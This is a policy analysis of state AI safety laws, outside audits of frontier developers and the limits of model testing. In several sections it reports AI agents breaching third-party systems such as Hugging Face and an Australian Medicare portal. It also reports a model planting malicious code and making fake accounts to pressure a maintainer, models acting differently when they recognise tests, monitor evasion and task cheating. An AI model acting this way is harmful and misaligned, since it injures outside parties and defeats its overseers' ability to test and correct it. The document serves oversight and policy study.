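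The law covers catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives slightly wrong medical advice falls outside the definition, even if it harms thousands of people.

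A large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes its approach to ten topics, including how it decides whether a model has dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it manages the risks of models that only its own staff use. The statute doesn't prescribe what the approach must be. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

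Every frontier developer must publish a report on each new or substantially modified model by the day of its release. The report must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. It may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

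Developers give some of the information only to the state. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

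SB 53 also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel for reports, update the whistleblower every month and share the reports with directors every quarter. These protections cover only staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Other employees would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

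California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that fails to publish or submit a required document, makes a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, doesn't report an incident or doesn't follow its own framework. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large, and a company with annual revenue of $10 billion takes in that much in less than an hour. The EU's maximum fine for a general-purpose model is never below €15 million. Because California's fines are so small, the state probably relies more on embarrassment than on the money to make developers comply.

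### How New York and Illinois differ

Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes an earlier version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act's final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The final version drops the audit requirement and follows California's law much more closely.

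The final text, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, is still stricter than SB 53 in several ways. Developers must describe their safety practices "in detail" and report incidents within 72 hours. That period starts when a developer determines that an incident has happened or knows enough to reasonably believe one has, so delaying a formal conclusion doesn't extend the deadline. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules and may add reporting requirements.

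Large developers must also file a statement with that office, naming their main owners and contacts, and pay a share of its costs. They may not develop or operate a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The office registers developers but doesn't decide whether their models are safe. A developer that fails to file can be fined $1,000 a day.

Illinois is the only one of the three states to require an outside audit. Under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, large developers must hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act passed the House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026.

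The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The bill, the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, gives the same starting date for the duty to have a framework. A company that releases a model every four months would release about four between the signing of the law and the start of audits.

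| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 1 January 2028 |
| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, from 1 January 2028 |
| Who receives incident reports | Office of Emergency Services | Office within the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security |
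| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection in the law itself | Yes | No | Yes |

In Illinois, the developer chooses and pays the auditor, as employers do in New York City. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* (2026), the auditor may have no financial interest in the developer beyond the fee, and the fee can't depend on the result. These rules prevent the most direct kind of bribe, but they don't stop an auditor from being lenient in the hope of getting next year's contract, which is the problem the Gujarat trial found in pollution audits.

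California has started to regulate auditors without making frontier developers hire them. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two laws from 2026. SB 813 has a state agency bring together working groups to set standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and bans anyone not on it from offering AI audits. Virginia has ordered a study of how to license auditors.

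Other states may follow the same model, since CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. The GW Regulatory Studies Center, at George Washington University, argues that many developers will probably follow the strictest common standard wherever they operate, so these three states could in effect set a national standard even if no others pass similar laws. The Illinois audit might then give people in the other 49 states some assurance, although a developer could limit the audit to what Illinois requires.

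### The case for "trust but verify"

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, gives the fullest defence of this kind of law. It argues that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma": if they regulate too early, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for good evidence, serious harm may come first. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by making companies produce the evidence. Because the companies have most of the technical expertise, the state trusts them to design their own safety practices and disclose what they find, while public bodies check their claims.

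Suppose five developers publish frameworks, and four of them promise to run the same test for help with biological weapons before every release. Officials then know that the test is practical, and have a good argument for requiring it of the fifth. If a model passes the test and still helps someone make a weapon, officials learn from an incident report that the test is inadequate. They can learn both things without having had to guess the right test in 2025.

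The Carnegie report argues that early decisions about implementation will shape how California manages these risks for years, especially decisions about which companies the rules should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incoming information about incidents. These decisions involve trade-offs. For instance, a detailed framework is easier to check, but it also gives a developer more commitments that it could break and may tell attackers more about its defences. The report recommends that California build on SB 53 by strengthening the organisations that evaluate models, ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and preparing for AI that fully automates AI research.

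SB 53 does much more to require disclosures from developers than to verify them. The Office of Emergency Services receives summaries and reviews incident reports, but the statute gives it no power to test a model or inspect a company's records. The attorney general can sue over a false statement, but somebody first has to discover that it's false, and in many cases that would have to be an employee.

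Since working on the report, one of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has moved to Anthropic, another has joined the Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. These moves suggest that companies and regulators are hiring from the same small group that independent experts come from, which will make it harder to find verifiers with no ties to a developer.

### What is known about compliance

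SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but there is little public evidence of how well it works. The first official report on critical safety incidents is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The attorney general's first report on whistleblowers is due from the same date. Both will contain only anonymous, combined information, and the public can't request the underlying reports. New York's office won't publish its first report until 2028.

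The frameworks are easier to see, but they are limited evidence of the law's effect. The legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* likewise concludes that much of the law codifies what large companies already claimed to do. Codifying these practices can still be useful, because a company can no longer drop its framework when a competitor pulls ahead. A company tightening its rules, or delaying a release to comply with them, would be better evidence of the law's effect.

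The number of reported incidents will also be hard to interpret. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that nothing met the legal definition, or that a developer did not report an incident. New York City's hiring law creates similar ambiguity when an employer posts no audit.

A lawyer quoted in Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) describes an incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents coordinated, got around security controls and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026) states that it's unclear whether this attack, or any other incident in the past year, had to be reported. Much of what the public knows about such incidents comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

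### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

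SB 53 was in force at the time, and its 15-day deadline is much shorter than the gap between June and September. But a deadline matters only if the event is reportable. California and New York both define a critical safety incident as one of four things:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
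- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A breach with minor effects doesn't fit the first three. The fourth would apply only if the agent had deceived OpenAI itself and its conduct also pointed to a much larger danger. Getting past the defences of someone else's computer isn't enough. On the known facts, OpenAI probably had no duty to report the breach, and New York's 72-hour deadline would have made no difference.

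Even if a breach was reportable, the Australian government might not have learned of it. The developer would have reported it confidentially to an office in California, which may forward the report to the US federal government and various state bodies. Neither state requires the developer to tell the owner of the affected system.

An incident-reporting duty would have to be triggered by what the model did, rather than by how much harm followed, to cover this case. It could require a developer to file a report whenever its model entered a computer system without permission and reached private data, and to tell the system's owner within 72 hours. American crash reporting also applies regardless of fault, but it requires a crash, so it didn't cover Waymo's drives into closed freeway lanes.

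A deadline that starts at discovery has no effect until someone notices the breach, so developers would also have to log what their agents do and review the logs for such events. This would cost money and produce false alarms, for example when an agent opens a page that its owner forgot to protect. Regulators may accept this, given that NHTSA already expects thousands of crash reports a year.

### Rules the developer wrote itself

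Critics object that these laws judge a company by rules it wrote. For example, suppose two developers test how often their models can break into a well-defended computer. The first promises in its framework not to release a model that succeeds in more than 5% of attempts. The second promises to apply "appropriate safeguards" if its safety team considers the risk significant. Both models succeed in 7% of attempts, and both companies release them. The first has broken the law, but the second very likely hasn't, although its model is just as dangerous.

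The first developer could also raise its limit to 10%, release the model and publish the change with a justification within 30 days. A maker of medical AI generally can't lower a pass mark this way under an FDA change-control plan. SB 53 still requires the developer's justification to be public and not misleading.

An outside audit could make the problem worse if the auditor checks only whether the company followed its framework, because a vaguer framework is easier to follow. New York's requirement that companies describe their practices in detail should help a little, especially if the state's new office uses its rulemaking power to define how much detail is enough.

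Supporters reply that nobody yet knows the right rules, which is largely true of numerical limits. No evidence shows whether the limit in the example should be 5% or 10%, or whether the test predicts real attacks. A limit fixed by law in 2025 would probably look arbitrary by now. Letting companies set different limits may be the best way to find out which ones work.

The reply is much less convincing about procedure. A state can require a company to choose a limit before it sees the results, and to announce a weaker limit before releasing the model rather than a month later, without knowing the correct limit itself. Uncertainty also doesn't justify the narrow definition of an incident. If the law is meant to collect evidence, near misses and minor breaches are some of the most useful evidence, because officials can learn from them before anyone dies. By that standard, SB 53 requires too little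 information, even if it's right to leave the safety rules open.

### The ASSURE Act

California may soon rewrite the law. In September 2026 Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security measures and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. The resulting recommendations, published in November, call for baseline safety standards, independent testing throughout a model's development and a state power to shut down dangerous models in an emergency, according to *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (Newsroom America, 2026). Newsom accused President Trump of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse" by leaving regulation to the companies, which SB 53 also does to some extent.

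On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the ASSURE Act, which goes in the direction Newsom recommended. It is still a bill, and its details may change. According to Bauer-Kahan, the state would assign evaluators to work inside large frontier developers. Developers would have to assess a model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. The Office of Emergency Services could issue emergency orders, which Newsweek reports could suspend a model's training, use or release.

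The bill would widen the definition of a critical safety incident to include the past summer's loss-of-control incidents. Developers would have to report an incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. Whether the new definition would have covered the Medicare breach depends on the bill's final wording, and someone would still have to inform the Australian government.

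AB 1 would also change who has to comply. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue. That would close a gap, because a well-funded start-up can train a very capable model long before it earns $500 million. In *RTFB*, a close reading of the bill, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) adds that it would lower the computing threshold to 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's, and treat AI that improves itself as a catastrophic risk. Mowshowitz strongly supports the bill but expects its drafters to fix some technical problems.

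State-assigned evaluators would avoid the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which is that a developer can shop around for a lenient auditor. They could also watch tests as they happen instead of reading about them afterwards. But an evaluator who works in a developer's office for years may come to share the company's view of its risks, or hope for a job there. California could conceivably guard against this with back-checks like those in the Gujarat trial.

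Attorney General Rob Bonta is sponsoring the bill, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on AI safety legislation after taking office in January. Bonta is also sponsoring a companion bill, SB 27, which would let the state limit how much computing power developers devote to frontier research. Congress could still block both bills. A bipartisan discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, would override state laws on AI model development for three years and could conflict with some of California's proposed requirements for testing and controlling that development, according to Newsweek.

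## Outside testing and audit of frontier developers in practice

From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an auditor, and California's AB 1 would place state evaluators inside them. Outsiders already examine frontier developers, but only if the companies agree. In 2026 some of these outsiders saw far more than before, so their work gives an idea of what a legal duty to accept audits could achieve.

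### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest proposal for such audits. An auditor would check a developer's safety and security claims, and judge its systems and practices against relevant standards, using deep access to non-public information. That could include a model's internal workings, training records, the allocation of computing power and interviews with staff. Several of the writers work for organisations that might do the auditing, so they have a stake in the idea, but they are frank about how much of it is still impossible.

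An audit deserves more trust if the auditor examined more evidence and made fewer assumptions, so Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | Access and scope | Reliance on the company's statements | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public information, mainly about one system | Heavy | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline for frontier AI |
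| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and a broader look at risks across the company | Less | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Less again | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The same range, with enough evidence to rule out significant deception | Very little | Not yet feasible |

Suppose a developer claims that none of its unreleased models can reach the open internet without permission. At AAL-1, an auditor might test the restrictions on one model and accept the company's word that the others are restricted in the same way. At AAL-2, the auditor could also interview engineers and inspect other teams' records. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the company had not hidden a model or altered its records. Brundage and colleagues consider this beyond what current technology and organisations can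 do, and want companies to start with small trials.

The proposed audits would cover the company as well as the model because a model can cause harm without being sold. Thieves might steal it, or staff might let it run unsupervised on the company's own computers. Testing the model would not reveal poor security or supervision at the company. The certifier of PIP's breast implants made the opposite mistake by inspecting the manufacturer's procedures but not the implants.

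AI audits also go out of date quickly. Brundage and colleagues want every finding to include its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Auditors could review a company's management periodically, look again after a major release or serious incident, and use automated monitoring for things that change daily.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models, carried out the closest outside examination of a frontier developer in 2026. It had begun with narrower work, reviewing a risk report that Anthropic published in February. The report argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with this conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, but found Anthropic's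 evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

The later assessment went much deeper. From 12 August to 29 October, METR studied whether AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Its team was equivalent to two and a half full-time people (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The team reviewed test scores for released and unreleased models, training compute records, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests for information.

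METR's main measurement used an index that combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before.

This estimate is fragile. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, which reflects uncertainty in each model's score but not in METR's choice of models. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks are. When METR added models from other developers, it fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress and so exaggerated the later jump, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

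Most of the team nevertheless concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with clear instructions and gradable results. They would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. They confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, and guessed that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight, since a researcher who sets up experiments in an hour may still have to wait days for the results.

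The team also relied on evidence the public can't see. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and point out where a redaction mattered. Readers can examine the benchmark estimate but have to trust METR's judgement on the rest.

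Anthropic said it had removed confidential details that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, because publishing methods for faster AI research could speed up what METR was worried about. But it only justifies keeping the details from competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving full audit reports to a company's board and, in some cases, to regulators, and a shorter version to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, similarly wants Congress to demand the unredacted report.

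METR's access was most valuable when it checked Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, according to Brinsa, Anthropic put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. It concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring" (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*).

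A factor of 1.97 is less than 2, so an auditor who only checked the public sentence for accuracy might have passed it. The exact figure mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at roughly double the earlier rate of progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought the company might already have crossed its early-warning threshold. Estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, so no one could be certain whether the true factor was above or below 2. A rule that depends on such an estimate should also state how the company must treat the uncertainty.

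METR staff member Ajeya Cotra went further in a personal post, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), writing that the company appeared to have crossed the threshold already. On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR may have influenced the timing, but Anthropic had already told investors that it might soon meet the threshold.

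### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

METR could publish criticism but had no power to stop a release. OpenAI's own testers had more effect in September 2026, when the company shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests.

This is unusually good evidence that a developer's internal tests can change its decisions, since OpenAI had a commercial reason to go ahead. It is weaker evidence that the public can rely on such tests, because OpenAI chose both the tests and the standard, and a company in greater need of money could choose less demanding ones.

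OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. The company may have fixed the underlying problem, or it may have trained the model to behave well in situations resembling the tests. An outside auditor could help tell which by using tests the developer hadn't seen.

Timing can prevent that kind of check. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a way to bypass the safeguards on an earlier version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem before release, but AISI could not properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The public therefore had only OpenAI's assurance that the fix worked.

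### Why a test may not predict behaviour in use

AISI's experts needed six hours to get around GPT-5.5's safeguards. A tester who stopped after one hour could honestly have reported finding no way through. A test result is hard to interpret unless it states how much effort went into drawing out the model's abilities, which evaluators call "elicitation". Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 5% of attempts. A tester who tries once will see it fail 95% of the time, but a criminal who tries 50 times has a 92% chance of at least one success, if the attempts are independent. A criminal may also have better tools or more knowledge of the subject than the tester.

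The wording of a test can also affect how a model behaves. Anthropic studied how its models had behaved when cybersecurity tests went wrong, partly by replaying the records with small changes. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked much less often if the record contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Claude Mythos 5 was more willing to admit that it might have caused harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

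Tests can also omit the situation that later causes trouble. Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of how badly Mythos 5 would behave in one of these incidents. The company had never tried an exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits and also gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real. It has since added one, but expects other gaps remain.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Drivers also change their behaviour when an examiner sits beside them, but the examiner can assume they know the road is real. An AI model in a test often has good reason to think its surroundings are artificial. Testers therefore have to work out whether a model that does something harmful would do the same to real people, and whether one that behaves well would do so unobserved.

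### AISI's cyber test in July 2026

AISI's own test shows how difficult these questions are. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran AI agents on two cybersecurity challenges with internet access on and the models' cyber safeguards off. The institute's technical paper, quoted by the software developer Willison, reports 19 instances over 122 attempts in which agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Out-Law News reports that the agents used Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

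In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and made fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI knows of no harm from any of the incidents but still treated them as a serious security incident.

AISI couldn't yet tell when, or how far, the agent understood that its actions were real. Constellation Research's *UK's AISI finds 19 instances* quotes AISI as describing the evidence as a "mixed picture". If the agent believed it was in a fictional exercise, the test might reveal little about how it would treat a person it knew to be real. Anthropic looked into the same question after Mythos 5 uploaded malicious code to a public software library during one of the company's tests. When Anthropic replayed the record with clearer signs that the setting was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but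 its actions did not meaningfully change. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An evaluation that only asked the model about harm would have given a misleadingly good result.

Anthropic also recreated the incident in a simulation to see how newer models would behave. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the setting was simulated. The lower rate is encouraging, but nobody can be sure how the newer models would behave on a real network.

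Testers therefore have to choose between simulations and real systems. Simulations are safe, but a capable model may detect them. Testing on real systems is more convincing but can hurt people who never agreed to take part. Testers often also switch off a model's safeguards to see everything it can do, which makes any mistake in the setup more dangerous.

Anthropic's incidents came from such a mistake. Its models were meant to work in a closed simulation, but an error by an outside partner or in the shared set-up left them connected to the internet, and they broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic initially said the models had attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. After a fuller investigation, it concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real. One of its new monitoring tools would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because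 the model's written reasoning led the tool to classify the targets as simulated.

Better isolation would probably have prevented these break-ins, and it is much easier to achieve than a perfectly behaved model. AISI is adding live monitoring and tighter network controls, and has searched about 40,000 records of earlier tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic's first search, of roughly 141,000 records, missed an incident from January 2026. Staff found it in August, before the outside investigation began, while collecting records to share with METR.

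These incidents don't show that the same models would attack strangers in ordinary use. The test instructions called for hacking, and the versions that companies sell have extra safeguards. But a government that orders more testing should also set rules for containing it, much as it would for a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses.

### The same test for every developer

METR examined one company in depth, so its findings can't show whether competitors are better or worse. Buyers and regulators also need tests that are the same for every developer. For example, a testing organisation might give AI agents from three developers the same 25 scenarios and find that the first cheats on its task in 1% of runs, the second in 4% and the third in 51%.

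The large differences are more reliable than the small one. If each of the 25 scenarios has the same number of runs, an agent that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%. The gap between the first two agents could therefore come largely from a single scenario. The third agent must have cheated in at least 13 scenarios to reach 51%.

Even a clear result wouldn't predict how often an agent will cheat on a customer's work, because the testers chose the scenarios. A public ranking would also give developers a reason to train for the test. The testers could limit this by keeping some scenarios secret and replacing them regularly, though new scenarios would make it harder to compare this year's models with last year's.

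### Who could do the auditing

METR's work at Anthropic took about 28 person-weeks and studied a single question. Four assessments of that size a year at each of the five or so frontier developers would keep only roughly a dozen people busy. Brundage and colleagues want broader audits that cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and social harms such as addiction to AI. Few people understand even one of these areas well enough to challenge a developer's experts, and developers compete to hire those who do.

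Anthropic has engaged other evaluators, including SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with several more in October 2026, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Adding more firms won't necessarily improve audits. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes existing work on checking AI systems as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and discusses whether a recognised profession would help. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and creating a body that would inspect their work and could withdraw accreditation.

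METR doesn't accept payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies have given it access to models and free usage. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, which the Gujarat experiment addressed by paying pollution auditors from a central fund, but METR still needs companies to give it access.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start running without permission. It found that they plausibly could on a small scale, but couldn't make such an operation hard to shut down. METR disclosed that it had let any of the companies withdraw silently before approving the use of their information. It also objected only to redactions it considered important, and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither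 well supported nor central to the assessment. These terms are understandable in a voluntary project, but they meant that a company with something serious to hide could have withdrawn.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify a financial auditor, and that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The strongest criticism is the one about authority. METR did publish an unwelcome finding about the August report, which suggests that it can judge independently, but Anthropic still decided which evidence the public saw. A law could give auditors a right to information that companies can't withdraw. Brundage and colleagues would also require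 auditors to disclose financial ties and to wait before moving between auditing and industry.

Even with stronger rights, auditors would have no agreed standard to apply. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people are discussing audits before companies have made claims precise enough to check. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and a model may score well on a behaviour test because training taught it to pass. Cotra therefore wants companies to publish more of their evidence so that other researchers can work out a good standard, which Anthropic's redactions make harder.

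The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) also supports outside assessment with conditions. Outsiders can reduce conflicts of interest and bring expertise that a developer lacks. But for their work to be useful, tests have to measure what their designers intend, and assessors need a realistic idea of how people will use or misuse the system. Assessors must also know which risks to look for, and the Center finds little agreement on that. A legislature can settle part of this by naming the risks an audit must cover, but passing a law doesn't produce a valid test.

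## The duties the cases share and what a minimal baseline would contain

The eight cases, from aircraft to voluntary audits, share several duties that legislators could adopt for AI, while other duties suit only one kind of product.

### The eight cases compared

| Case | What it covers | Who tests | What goes on record | Who checks | Changes | Reports | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
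| Aircraft | Each design, including software | Manufacturer | Linked requirements, code and test results | FAA or EASA; in the US, partly the manufacturer's own staff | Manufacturer works out which evidence still holds | Accidents and other safety occurrences | The authority, by refusing approval or grounding the fleet |
| Medical devices (US) | Each device, for a stated use | Maker | Performance results and any change-control plan | FDA, before sale for most AI devices | New application for significant changes, unless an authorised plan covers them | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions | FDA, by refusing the device or ordering a recall |
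| Driverless cars (US) | The vehicle, and in some states permission to drive | Manufacturer | Proof of meeting federal standards, which don't cover driving | NHTSA after sale; state permit offices | Company updates the software itself | Crashes | NHTSA, by recall; some states, by suspending permits |
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Listed uses, and AI in some regulated products | Maker | Technical file, kept for ten years | Usually the maker; a notified body for some systems | New assessment for substantial changes | Serious incidents | National authorities |
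| New York City hiring law | An employer's use of a tool | Auditor whom the employer or vendor pays | Public summary of selection rates | The same auditor; the city, mostly after complaints | Next yearly audit | Audit results only | Nobody, however unequal the results |
| Approval of frontier models (proposed) | Each model, sometimes from before training | Developer, private verifiers or government examiners | Test plans and results | Regulator | Unsettled | Varies by proposal | Regulator, by refusing release |
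| State laws on frontier developers | Mainly large developers' own safety rules | Developer | Public framework and a report on each model | State officials; in Illinois, also an auditor from 2028 | New report for a substantially modified model | Critical safety incidents | Nobody on safety grounds, though states can fine |
| Voluntary outside testing | Whatever the company agrees to | Developer and invited outsiders | Reports, sometimes redacted | Evaluators the company admits | New review if the company agrees | What the company chooses to disclose | Only the developer |

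All eight cases involve some testing and written records, and in most the maker does the testing. They differ much more in what happens after the testing and record-keeping. In three cases, no outside authority can stop a product on safety grounds.

Some of these differences make sense. Aviation authorities can approve every design because designs are few and change slowly, and the scrutiny is worthwhile because one failure can kill hundreds of people. No authority could examine thousands of CV-sorting tools as closely. Crashes are also much easier to notice and report than bias in hiring. Tests are harder to transfer between sectors than record-keeping. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which considers clinical trials and aviation as models for AI, notes that people disagree more about what an AI evaluation should measure than about a clinical endpoint or an airworthiness standard.

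Other differences are historical. Brundage and colleagues point out that many industries got strict outside oversight only after serious accidents, and that American aviation standards rose sharply after a 1956 collision over the Grand Canyon. But regulation doesn't always require a disaster. Airline industry leaders supported the first federal aviation law, in 1926, because they thought people wouldn't fly in large numbers until flying was safer.

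### A candidate baseline

The baseline below combines duties from the eight cases, and no legislature has enacted it in this form. It would apply to frontier models and to AI that helps make decisions in areas where the law already protects people, such as hiring and medical care, but not to a photo filter.

| Duty | Failure it prevents | Least that would count as compliance | Supporting case |
|---|---|---|---|
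| Identify the product and a responsible firm | Nobody knows who uses a system or who must fix it | A public register entry with a version number and one legally answerable company | New York City, where outsiders can't tell which employers use covered tools |
| State the uses and limits | People rely on the system in conditions nobody tested | A short statement of its tasks, its users and the conditions it can't handle | Aviation's operational domain |
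| Test before release by a recorded method | The maker reports its best run, or lowers the pass mark after a bad one | A method, sample size and pass mark dated before the results, and a record of every run | The FDA's change-control plans |
| Keep a technical file | Reviewers see fragments and nobody assesses the whole | One file with the test records and known hazards, which an inspector can get within 30 days | The 737 MAX, whose certification documents never evaluated MCAS as a complete function |
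| Follow rules for changes | An update makes a tested product unsafe | The recorded tests again before each significant update, and a new assessment for any new use | Medical devices |
| Report incidents | A fault recurs because outsiders never hear of it | A report on any listed event within a fixed number of days, and notice to whoever it affected | The breach of Australia's Medicare portal |
| Accept a check the maker doesn't control | The maker is mistaken, or its auditor is lenient | Retests of products that the regulator picks, by testers it assigns | The Gujarat pollution audits |
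| Obey orders to correct | A product stays in use after officials learn that it is dangerous | An authority that can restrict or withdraw the product, with a quick appeal to a court | California's freeway ban on Waymo |

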